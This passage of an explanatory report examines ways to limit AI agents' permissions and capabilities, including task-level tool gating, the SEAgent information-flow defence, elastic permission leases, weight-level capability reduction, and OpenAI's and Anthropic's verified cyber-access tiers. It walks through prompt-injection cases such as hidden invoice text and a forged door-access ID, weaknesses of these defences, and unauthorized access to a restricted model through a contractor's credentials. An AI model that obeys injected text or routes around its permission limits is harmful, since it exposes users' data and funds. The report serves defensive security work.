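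Keyword matching removed nine-tenths of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because it left the tools the attacker wanted. Administrators therefore cannot judge a restriction by how many permissions it removes. Showing the agent only the tools its next step needed cut the attack success rate from 100 to 25 per cent, and the authorisation rule stopped the remaining attacks.

The final figure is zero by design, because an agent cannot call a tool that the software has made unavailable. The 25 per cent depends on the test, because the authors wrote 20 of the 80 tasks to include a dangerous shortcut. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4, all gave these same two results, probably because the harness made most of them choose a tool from a very short list, which gave them little opportunity to refuse. The full method used about 17 per cent more tokens than showing the tools for the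 next step without checking authorisation.

A badly chosen λ was the main cause of lost usefulness. With λ at 0.5, the agent chose the dangerous shortcut and stopped because it lacked authorisation, so it failed half of the tasks that needed a risky tool.

The protection also depends on where the authorising facts come from. When hostile text could forge them, 25 per cent of attacks succeeded again. Some of the benchmark's authorisation rules are lenient. For example, reading an email establishes approval to delete it, although Iyer and Babu say that the approval comes from verified metadata or an explicit action by the user. A firm would need stricter rules for payments.

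### Following information from one tool to the next

The risk of using a tool can depend on what the agent did beforehand. For example, writing to the ledger is riskier when the assistant has just read a stranger's PDF. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which tracks such connections. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules whatever the agent decides to do.

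In SEAgent, each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or untrusted. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for every movement of information between users, agents, tools and databases. It checks the graph for forbidden paths before each tool call. The main rule blocks any path from untrusted outside information to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity. Another rule stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool.

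AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In its tests, prompt injection succeeded in 39.14 per cent of cases against an unprotected agent and in none with SEAgent. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that separates tools from one another, reduced the success rate to 0.82 per cent. But IsolateGPT failed in up to 55 per cent of cases in another test, where the hostile text came from a database that its planning model searched.

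Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on API-Bank, a different set of tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls both when they put each task into a single request and when they kept it as a conversation with SEAgent's memory on.

| Tools needed | Single request, unprotected | Single request, SEAgent | Conversation, unprotected | Conversation, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
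| Two | 79.3 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 50.0 |
| Three or more | 63.4 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 77.8 |

In conversations, overall correctness fell from 72.97 to 68.29 per cent, a drop the paper calls modest, but correctness fell by about a third on tasks that needed two tools. It appeared to rise on tasks that needed three or more, but the percentages fit a sample as small as nine, so the gain could come from a single task.

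The two tests used different tasks, so they don't show how much ordinary work SEAgent would have blocked on AgentDojo while stopping every attack. This matters to the joinery firm because its assistant has to read outside documents and then record the results. The main rule blocks both the bookkeeper's honest request and the hostile one if the administrator labels the ledger as highly sensitive, and allows both if the label is low.

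SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of the single-request tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would stop these false alarms, but it would also let attackers reach the agent through Wikipedia, since anyone can edit it.

SEAgent allows any action that matches none of its rules, which is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A forgotten rule therefore leaves a gap that may go unnoticed. When a rule requires asking the user, the user can answer "Always allow this pattern", so users who approve requests out of habit can weaken this system too.

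SEAgent handles memory more carefully. It clears the agent's context after each request and records where every stored item came from. If the agent retrieves an old item, SEAgent restores that item's connections too. For example, a malicious line from an invoice read on Monday would still count as a stranger's text on Tuesday, when the assistant might have access to email.

### Lending permissions for a limited time

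Fixed rules may be too narrow for one task and too broad for the next. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" permissions, which an agent borrows and returns. Their scheme has five parts:

- a **baseline** of permissions that the agent always holds
- an **envelope**, set by the agent's owner, of further permissions it may borrow
- a **ceiling**, set by the organisation's security staff, of actions and combinations that it may never have
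- a **lease**, after which a borrowed permission expires
- a **budget** of points, which each borrowed permission uses up for as long as the agent holds it

The agent can see the price of each permission before it chooses a tool. Before any surcharge for repeated requests, the price is:

points per minute = power ÷ (1 − share of a forbidden combination already present)

In the example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The system forbids combining all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted input, private data, and a way to change things or communicate externally. With one of these present, a permission uses 1.5 times the basic amount of the agent's budget. With two, it uses three times the basic amount, and the system refuses any permission that would add the third, however large the budget. Each property counts until the session ends, even if the agent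 returns the permission, because the information is still in its context.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a simulation in which a hostile instruction tells a coding agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The system blocks it from publishing anything, and when the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight. By then it has had access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, which would be long enough to copy them, so the ban on publishing protects the code much more than the budget does.

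This simulation used no language model, and its numbers were chosen to show how the scheme behaves. The paper reports no measurements of how much the scheme reduces harm or how much useful work it prevents, and it leaves open whether models will respond to the prices. A model might ignore them, or leave its task unfinished to avoid spending points. An injected instruction could also use up the budget and stop legitimate work.

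### The invoice assistant's permissions, hour by hour

Suppose a full-access grant gives the joinery firm's assistant eight permissions all day: to read invoices, read bank statements, read the payroll, use its own spreadsheet, write to the ledger, change payment details, send email and open web pages. On an invented but ordinary day, it needs far fewer:

| Time | Job | Permissions needed |
|---|---|---|
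| 9 to 10 | Match invoices with payments | Invoices, bank statement, spreadsheet |
| 10 to 11 | The bookkeeper checks the list | None |
| 11 to 12 | Enter the checked items in the ledger | Spreadsheet, ledger |
| 12 to 4 | No work for the assistant | None |
| 4 to 5 | Ask suppliers for missing bills | Spreadsheet, email |

One way to compare the two arrangements is to multiply the number of permissions by the hours the assistant holds them. Full access comes to 8 × 8 = 64 permission-hours, while the day's work requires 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, or 11 per cent of that. The assistant never needs access to the payroll or the web, or permission to change payment details.

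When the assistant has each permission matters more than how many it has in total. It reads the dishonest supplier's hidden text between 9 and 10. If it had full access then, it could immediately change a competitor's payment details or email the bank statement to a stranger, but the three permissions it has for that hour allow neither.

Under elastic permissions, reading invoices could be part of the free baseline. The invoices bring in untrusted input and the bank statement adds private data, so two of the three forbidden properties are present and the point rates triple. Reading the statement then uses 3 points a minute. Adding write access to the spreadsheet raises this to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 points a minute, assuming that writing a private file doesn't count as an outside or state-changing action. If the assistant has only read access for 50 minutes and adds write access for the last ten,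 it uses 50 × 3 + 10 × 12 = 270 points. Holding both permissions for the whole hour would use 720 points and require renewing write access twice, because its lease lasts only 20 minutes.

The later jobs are harder to protect. The spreadsheet contains private bank data and words copied from invoices, so the hidden instruction may have been copied too. Starting a new session at 4 o'clock does not help if the assistant opens the same spreadsheet. Once the assistant can also send email, all three forbidden properties are present and the system should refuse. The system should also refuse at 11 o'clock if the firm treats writing to the ledger as a state-changing action.

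The bookkeeper would therefore have to approve two exceptions that day, one for the ledger entries and one for the emails. That is much less tiring than approving every command, and the bookkeeper can check each batch as a whole. It still takes some effort, and a firm that also lets its assistant answer suppliers throughout the day would have to approve many more exceptions.

### Who writes the policy

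The table of hours was easy to write because the day's work was already known. A real request may be as short as "sort out this month's invoices", which leaves it unclear whether the assistant should make ledger entries or write to suppliers. A read-only policy will leave the job unfinished if the bookkeeper wanted both, while a policy that allows every action the request might cover comes close to full access.

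A model could read the request and propose the permissions, but Christodorescu and colleagues warn against relying on a component that only usually gets the answer right. If it refuses improper access 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the requests that get through. Tasks are often too vague to determine which permissions to grant, and the clarifying details may be in documents that an outsider wrote. In the invoice example, the assistant might read in a supplier's letter that it needs to update a bank account, which could be a necessary part of the job or the start of a fraud.

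Choosing the level at which to enforce the policy is also hard. For agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing, a rule about clicks is of little use, because the same click can open a message on one page and approve a payment on another. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites. This makes the effect of an action clearer, but the website's developers have to supply information about what each request does.

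Most of this work happened before the tests began. Iyer and Babu gave their software a precise goal for every task, such as "email sent", as well as the plain-English request. Two people had labelled the risk of each tool, choosing the higher level when they disagreed. Ji and colleagues had a model draft SEAgent's labels, which people then corrected. These are reasonable ways to test enforcement, but they leave out the mistakes a busy administrator would make with unfamiliar tools and vague requests.

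Elastic permissions reduce the need to predict what a task will require, because the agent can request more permissions as it works. Someone still has to set the envelope and ceiling and label every tool correctly. Every route to a resource must also pass through the system that issues permissions. Otherwise, an agent that loses one tool may do the same work with another, as agents did in the joint testing exercise.

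### Permitted calls that add up to harm

An attacker can sometimes do harm through the tools a task needs. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, an earlier defence in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request and a separate model handles untrusted text. In their test, a homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the identity number in a recent message. The attacker added text to the message that replaced the daughter's number with the attacker's own. The agent made exactly the calls it had planned, in the right order, but gave the attacker access to the door.

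The same could happen if the bookkeeper asks the assistant to update a supplier's bank details from the supplier's latest letter. The job requires permission to change those details, so a system that grants only what the task needs will allow the change. Iyer and Babu say their method does not prevent this kind of attack, which supplies bad information to an authorised tool. Phoning the supplier to confirm the new details would be a better defence than narrowing the permission.

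Harm can also build up over several actions. It may be acceptable for an agent to make a few small purchases or read one customer's record, but not to make a hundred purchases or copy every record. Iyer and Babu give each tool a fixed risk level, which cannot show when a safe tool becomes dangerous in combination with others. SEAgent and the elastic scheme do better because they track what the agent has already read, but their example rules cover kinds of information, not how many times the agent repeats an allowed action. The elastic budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but an agent can make many changes in a few minutes.

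Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action and examines the contents of a script before the agent runs it. This makes it harder to hide a dangerous operation among harmless ones within a single action. It may not help when the dangerous operation is split into steps that are hours apart, each of which seems to follow from the user's request.

### A malicious user who needs the same tools

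The tests of SEAgent and of Iyer and Babu's method cover outsiders who try to make an agent do something its user did not want. Iyer and Babu assume that the attacker cannot change the user's goal. Ji and colleagues include malicious users in their threat model but leave them out of the experiments, on the grounds that SEAgent keeps each user's history separate. Separate histories could stop one person from exploiting another's session, but they would not stop a fraudster working in their own.

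The fraudster with stolen invoices needs to read one folder and write altered copies to another. An honest user redesigning the firm's invoices needs the same two permissions. Least privilege would deny the fraudster access to the payroll and the ledger, which the fraud does not require, but would allow both permissions, so it need not change any of the four factors in the earlier expression for expected harm.

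Anthropic's classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user has authorised, so a clear request for a harmful action can count in favour of allowing it. The classifier has rules against sending private data outside that even a user's request should not override, but Anthropic says the user can leave the mode that uses the classifier or run the command themselves. An employer could set limits on the agent that a dishonest bookkeeper cannot change, but a fraudster with a personal account sets their own limits.

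Limiting the model's own abilities could affect such a user more directly. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, do this by changing the weight matrices, the large tables of numbers that a model uses in its calculations. They rewrite a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. The setting g determines how many parts the model may use, so a lower g leaves it with fewer possible calculations. Cutting parts from a finished model badly damages it, so the researchers trained the model further, both at randomly chosen settings and at the full one, to make it lose ability gradually as g is lowered.

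They tested small models, with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on puzzles such as whether a string of brackets was balanced. At the lowest setting, which used about 6 per cent of the parts, the models kept between 72 and 99 per cent of their full accuracy, depending on the model and puzzle. Accuracy fell most on the harder puzzles. When the system started with few parts and added more only if the model was uncertain, one model kept 90 per cent of its accuracy on a text-search puzzle while using an average of 20 per cent of the parts. In another experiment, they reduced a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology with little effect on its knowledge of other subjects.

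The method can remove an ability that refusal would only hide. The researchers told a model to write a poem about the moon instead of answering the bracket puzzle. At high settings, the model stopped answering the puzzle, but a simple program could still read the correct answer from its activations. At the lowest settings, the program did little better than guessing.

Rauba and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so they did not measure how much harm the method prevents. They also warn that "capabilities can often be recovered by adaptation", which includes training the model further, and that clever prompting might recover some of them. Someone who has downloaded the model can restore the full setting. The method is therefore more promising for a provider that keeps the model on its own servers.

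Such a provider would still have to decide who gets which setting. In the experiments, the system received only the prompt and raised the setting when the model was uncertain. This would give more ability to anyone with a difficult request, harmful or not. The researchers suggest the system could also take into account the user's role and authorisation.

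## Limiting capabilities by who the user is

A provider that can adjust what its model will do still has to decide which users get access to more of its capabilities. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both set up checks to decide this in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often make the same requests. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix the flaws or use them to break in.

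### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot in February 2026 and is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products. Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

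Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Individuals need a paid plan and must pass an identity check, which includes a government ID according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security skills and the work they want to do. Red is open only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions for individuals. Buying a contract does not guarantee access to either tier.

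After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and in the Codex app the user then turns it on for a request. Analysts who forget this step get the same refusals as everyone else. This follows the principle of least privilege, because the looser safeguards are active only when someone asks for them.

Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, share it with outsiders or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI cannot tell from a prompt whether a system's owner has given permission, and criminals often falsely claim to have it. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that its identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but it expects them to reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards.

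In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how much the tiers change refusal. It gave the models advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits, and counted how many they completed.

| Model and access | Requests completed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3 |
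| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests because it removed only the filter outside the model. The model itself was still trained to refuse. Red gives access to a different model, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

A malicious user who gained access to Red would therefore have about 63 times as many of these requests completed as one with standard access (95 ÷ 1.5). One of OpenAI's example requests is for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts its browser cookies, which a password thief would want as much as a security tester would. The test measures whether a model responds, not whether the result works, so the harm would not necessarily rise 63-fold.

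GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity. But it scored lower on a test that combined finding flaws with writing reports on them, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test with the standard limit of 300 turns. A user who moves from Blue to Red therefore gets a model that refuses much less often but is more capable only at some tasks.

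By late November, the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, kept their standard safeguards under Blue and refused less only under Red. A newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red, and its API customers must connect from approved internet addresses.

### Anthropic's restricted release and its three tiers

Anthropic first restricted access to a whole model. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that the company released Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 large technology firms in April 2026 so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security workers. In October it divided the programme into three tiers and moved the Mythos partners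 into it.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each tier covers. The table compares them with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploits | None given |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work | None by default |
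| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploits | 75 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Attacks on critical systems such as power grids, with permission | 25 |

Individuals show Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must also confirm that they run background checks and control outgoing network traffic. A company's own testing team must provide proof of its security programme and of its members' experience. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

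Some activities stay forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data, so that it can look for misuse.

Anthropic's seat limits are stricter than anything OpenAI lists for Red. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the organisation is back within the limit. Anthropic advises giving the highest tier only to the few people whose work is still blocked in the tier below, and giving no special access to anyone outside security work. A firm on Anthropic's Team plan cannot follow this advice, because Defense Access applies to every user on that plan.

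Anthropic has considerably loosened its restrictions on the Mythos family. An independent researcher with a passport and a Pro subscription can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

### The same tools in every tier

These programmes change which model a person can use and what it refuses, but barely change access to memory, files or code execution. OpenAI's developer pages for *GPT-5.6 Sol*, *Daybreak Blue* and *Daybreak Red* list the same ten tools, including a code interpreter, a command line, file search and control of a computer's screen. The context window is 1,050,000 tokens for the standard model and Blue, but only 400,000 for Red, which is for the most trusted users. Anthropic says its programme adjusts only its cyber safeguards.

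The fraudster with stolen invoices can therefore use code execution without proving their identity. Providers have a commercial reason to allow this, because most customers of a coding agent need it to run code. They also have a practical reason, because an API customer can build a harness that runs the model's code but cannot as easily replace a model that refuses.

Verified access mainly changes how likely the model is to refuse, so it is poor evidence on whether withholding tools from some users reduces misuse. A provider could use the same identity checks to decide who gets long unattended runs or a command line, but neither company's programme does this.

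### Settings by role inside an organisation

In Claude Enterprise, an employer's administrator can allow memory for one group of staff but not another. According to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*, a role can grant a function only if the organisation has switched it on. Anthropic suggests an engineering role with code execution, a research role with memory, and a business role limited to chat, web search and projects. The joinery firm's receptionist would fit the business role.

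The bookkeeper's permissions are harder to set, because Claude has a single switch for code execution and file creation, so a firm cannot let the assistant create a spreadsheet without also letting it run code. Firms have finer control over connectors to outside services. For each role, they can block a connector, always allow it, or require approval, according to PromptArmor's *How Claude groups and roles enable your rollout*. For Claude Code, administrators can also control which commands it may run and which files it may open, as the consultancy Classmethod describes in *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise*. These settings are close to the task-level permissions that researchers have tested, but they stay the same from one task to the next.

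ChatGPT combines roles differently. In *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, OpenAI explains that one role can grant a permission that another role has set to "Off". If the firm turns off web search for its finance role, but the bookkeeper also belongs to a group testing new features with web search on, the bookkeeper has web search. "Off" means only that the role does not grant the permission, so an administrator has to check every role a person holds.

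Lockdown Mode is an exception. An administrator can assign it as a role, and its limits on network functions, such as live web search and agent mode, apply even if another role allows them. It helps against prompt injection by closing some of the routes through which an assistant could send out private data. OpenAI's *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025) lists separate settings for using Codex and for giving it internet access, so a school or university could let students use Codex without internet access.

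OpenAI lists custom roles for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans but not for its Business plan, so a small firm might have to pay for an enterprise contract to give its bookkeeper and receptionist different capabilities.

Like limits on each task, these settings can restrain a dishonest employee or an outsider, but not a criminal who owns the account.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let parents turn off memory on a teenager's linked account. Their main purpose is to protect the teenager. Turning off memory would be a weak limit on misuse, because a determined teenager could open another account or paste in old notes.

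### What the companies have published about results

In the earlier calculation with ten malicious users, the harm depended on how many of them were granted access. The most useful figure about verified access would therefore be the share of malicious applicants who are approved. It would also help to know how many approved accounts the companies later closed for misuse, and how often people misused the models before and after each restriction.

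OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages about these programmes don't include any of these figures, or even the number of applicants or rejections. Trend Hunter's *Tiered Cybersecurity Access Models* reports that OpenAI planned in April to extend its scheme to thousands of defenders, which gives some idea of the scheme's intended size but not of its accuracy.

As of its September report, Anthropic had detected no cyber misuse of its most capable models. This does not show that limiting capabilities by user reduces misuse, because the company's other safeguards may be the main reason.

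A provider could test its own checks fairly cheaply by hiring people to apply with false identities and invented security firms, and publishing how many it approved. This would measure how often false applicants get through, which is now a guess, but not how much harm the programme prevents.

### Stolen, lent and hijacked accounts

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that members of a private online forum got around the restriction on Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, and then used it regularly. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group used that person's credentials, along with public information from a data leak at another company. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks,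 but the restriction did nothing to ensure that.

An identity check would not have helped, because the contractor was a real person with real access. The companies' later rules focus more on securing accounts than on checking people. OpenAI's physical keys make a stolen password useless by itself. Anthropic makes approved organisations replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys for Defense Access. In the developer console, its two higher tiers already require API keys to be turned off. These rules directly address the stolen keys that several criminal groups used in 2026.

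Physical keys are less effective against someone who lends or rents out an account, because the owner can sign in with the key and then let another person type. They also cannot stop an intruder who controls a computer where an approved user has already signed in. In both cases the provider has to rely on noticing a change in the account's behaviour.

Ordinary accounts are easier to obtain in bulk than accounts that require identity checks. Anthropic has publicly made accusations about some 24,000 fraudulent accounts in connection with the alleged copying of its models, according to the news site Forkast. Identity checks would make an operation of that size much more expensive, even if they missed some frauds.

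Approved users are also more exposed than most people to attacks by outsiders. A malware analyst routinely gives the model hostile files, and the looser safeguards that help the analyst could also make the model more likely to carry out an instruction hidden in one of those files. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment. It advises customers to run them in a sandbox, away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and encourages Codex users to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions.

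An engineer who works on AI security standards makes a related objection in a TechRadar opinion article, and argues that a waiting list determines who gets into a programme but not whether it is safe to connect the model to a company's code and logs. That is right, so a firm with verified access still needs limits on each task. The firm should also know how to cut off the model's access before connecting it to anything.

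### The cost to honest researchers and small firms

Honest security workers face obstacles even without a verification scheme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Verified access is meant to reduce these refusals, and approval for defensive work can be quick. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and everyday work such as reviewing code needs no application.

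The higher tiers require much more. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with outside proof, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without such proof, it needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A skilled person who works alone would not meet the two-tester requirement. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews in two weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

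Verification mistakes can also disrupt users' access. In August 2026, OpenAI corrected an error in its verification process, removed the affected individuals' access to Daybreak Blue and told them to apply again. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several people wrote that their second application had failed. One had used Blue for more than a month. Another had failed three times and could no longer start the process.

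Either OpenAI had wrongly approved some people at first, or it was now wrongly rejecting some, unless its requirements had changed in between. OpenAI has not said which explanation is correct. At the time, it allowed no retries or appeals. By November, it was offering some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still could not override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

Even a good check on applicants needs a way to correct its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. A check that rejects 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and 5 per cent of the honest ones would turn away 90 malicious people and 495 honest ones. About 85 per cent of the rejected applicants would be honest, and ten malicious people would still get access.

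Both companies reduce the effect on smaller organisations. Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their request, and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI lets approved security companies use its models on behalf of customers who have no access of their own. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM and Cisco among these partners. A joinery firm could benefit from OpenAI's arrangement without applying for access, but an independent tester may see it as help for larger competitors.

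### Private companies deciding who is trusted

The schemes also give two companies a say in who can do some kinds of security work well. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to measure and may favour well-known applicants. Daybreak is not available in every region. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, reports that OpenAI was also restricting access for organisations and jurisdictions it considered higher risk.

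Anthropic is more open about its reasons. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and whether someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Because the US government takes part in Specialized Access, a European power company may need a review involving a foreign government before it can test its own grid at that level.

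A provider has to decide who gets which capabilities, because even giving everyone the same model affects who can do harm with it. Outside evidence makes this decision less arbitrary, since a company can more easily bend a general judgment of trustworthiness to favour its own customers than it can bend the findings of accreditation bodies or public records of discovered flaws. Both schemes are weakest in how they handle rejections, because an applicant's only formal recourse is to ask the same company again. An independent reviewer could hear disputed cases without knowing enough about the checks to help people evade them.

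### Models that anyone can download

None of these restrictions work for open-weight models, as O'Brien and colleagues recognised when they proposed theirs in 2023. The developer cannot check who is using a downloaded copy, switch off its tools or withdraw it. Forkast points out that people can quickly remove the safeguards from such a model and run it on computers with no outside connection.

The safeguards may be weak even without tampering. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped to develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi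 K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network. Many firms the size of the joinery have systems like these.

Moonshot tried a different kind of limit in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the reduction in hacking ability along with the model, before publishing the weights.

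The restricted model failed 19 per cent of the tasks, twice the unrestricted model's 9.5 per cent, but their predecessor failed 67 per cent. The restriction therefore undid only a small part of the improvement over the predecessor. Breaking into computers draws on the same skills as writing and repairing programs, so a developer can probably remove only part of the ability without making the model less useful to honest programmers. Someone with enough computing power could also retrain the downloaded model on attack material.

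Nobody can get around this limit by stealing an account, which is an advantage over verified access. But it applies to everyone, so defenders lose the same ability as attackers. It also doesn't restrict the other capabilities. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists a context window of one million tokens, more than twice what OpenAI gives its Red users, and anyone who runs the model can add memory, files and a command line.

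If a criminal is willing to switch models, restricting a commercial model can take away only its advantage over the best free one. In the institutes' test this advantage was still large, at 17 steps against 28.5. If open-weight models catch up, the restriction will prevent less harm, but honest users will face the same identity checks and delays.
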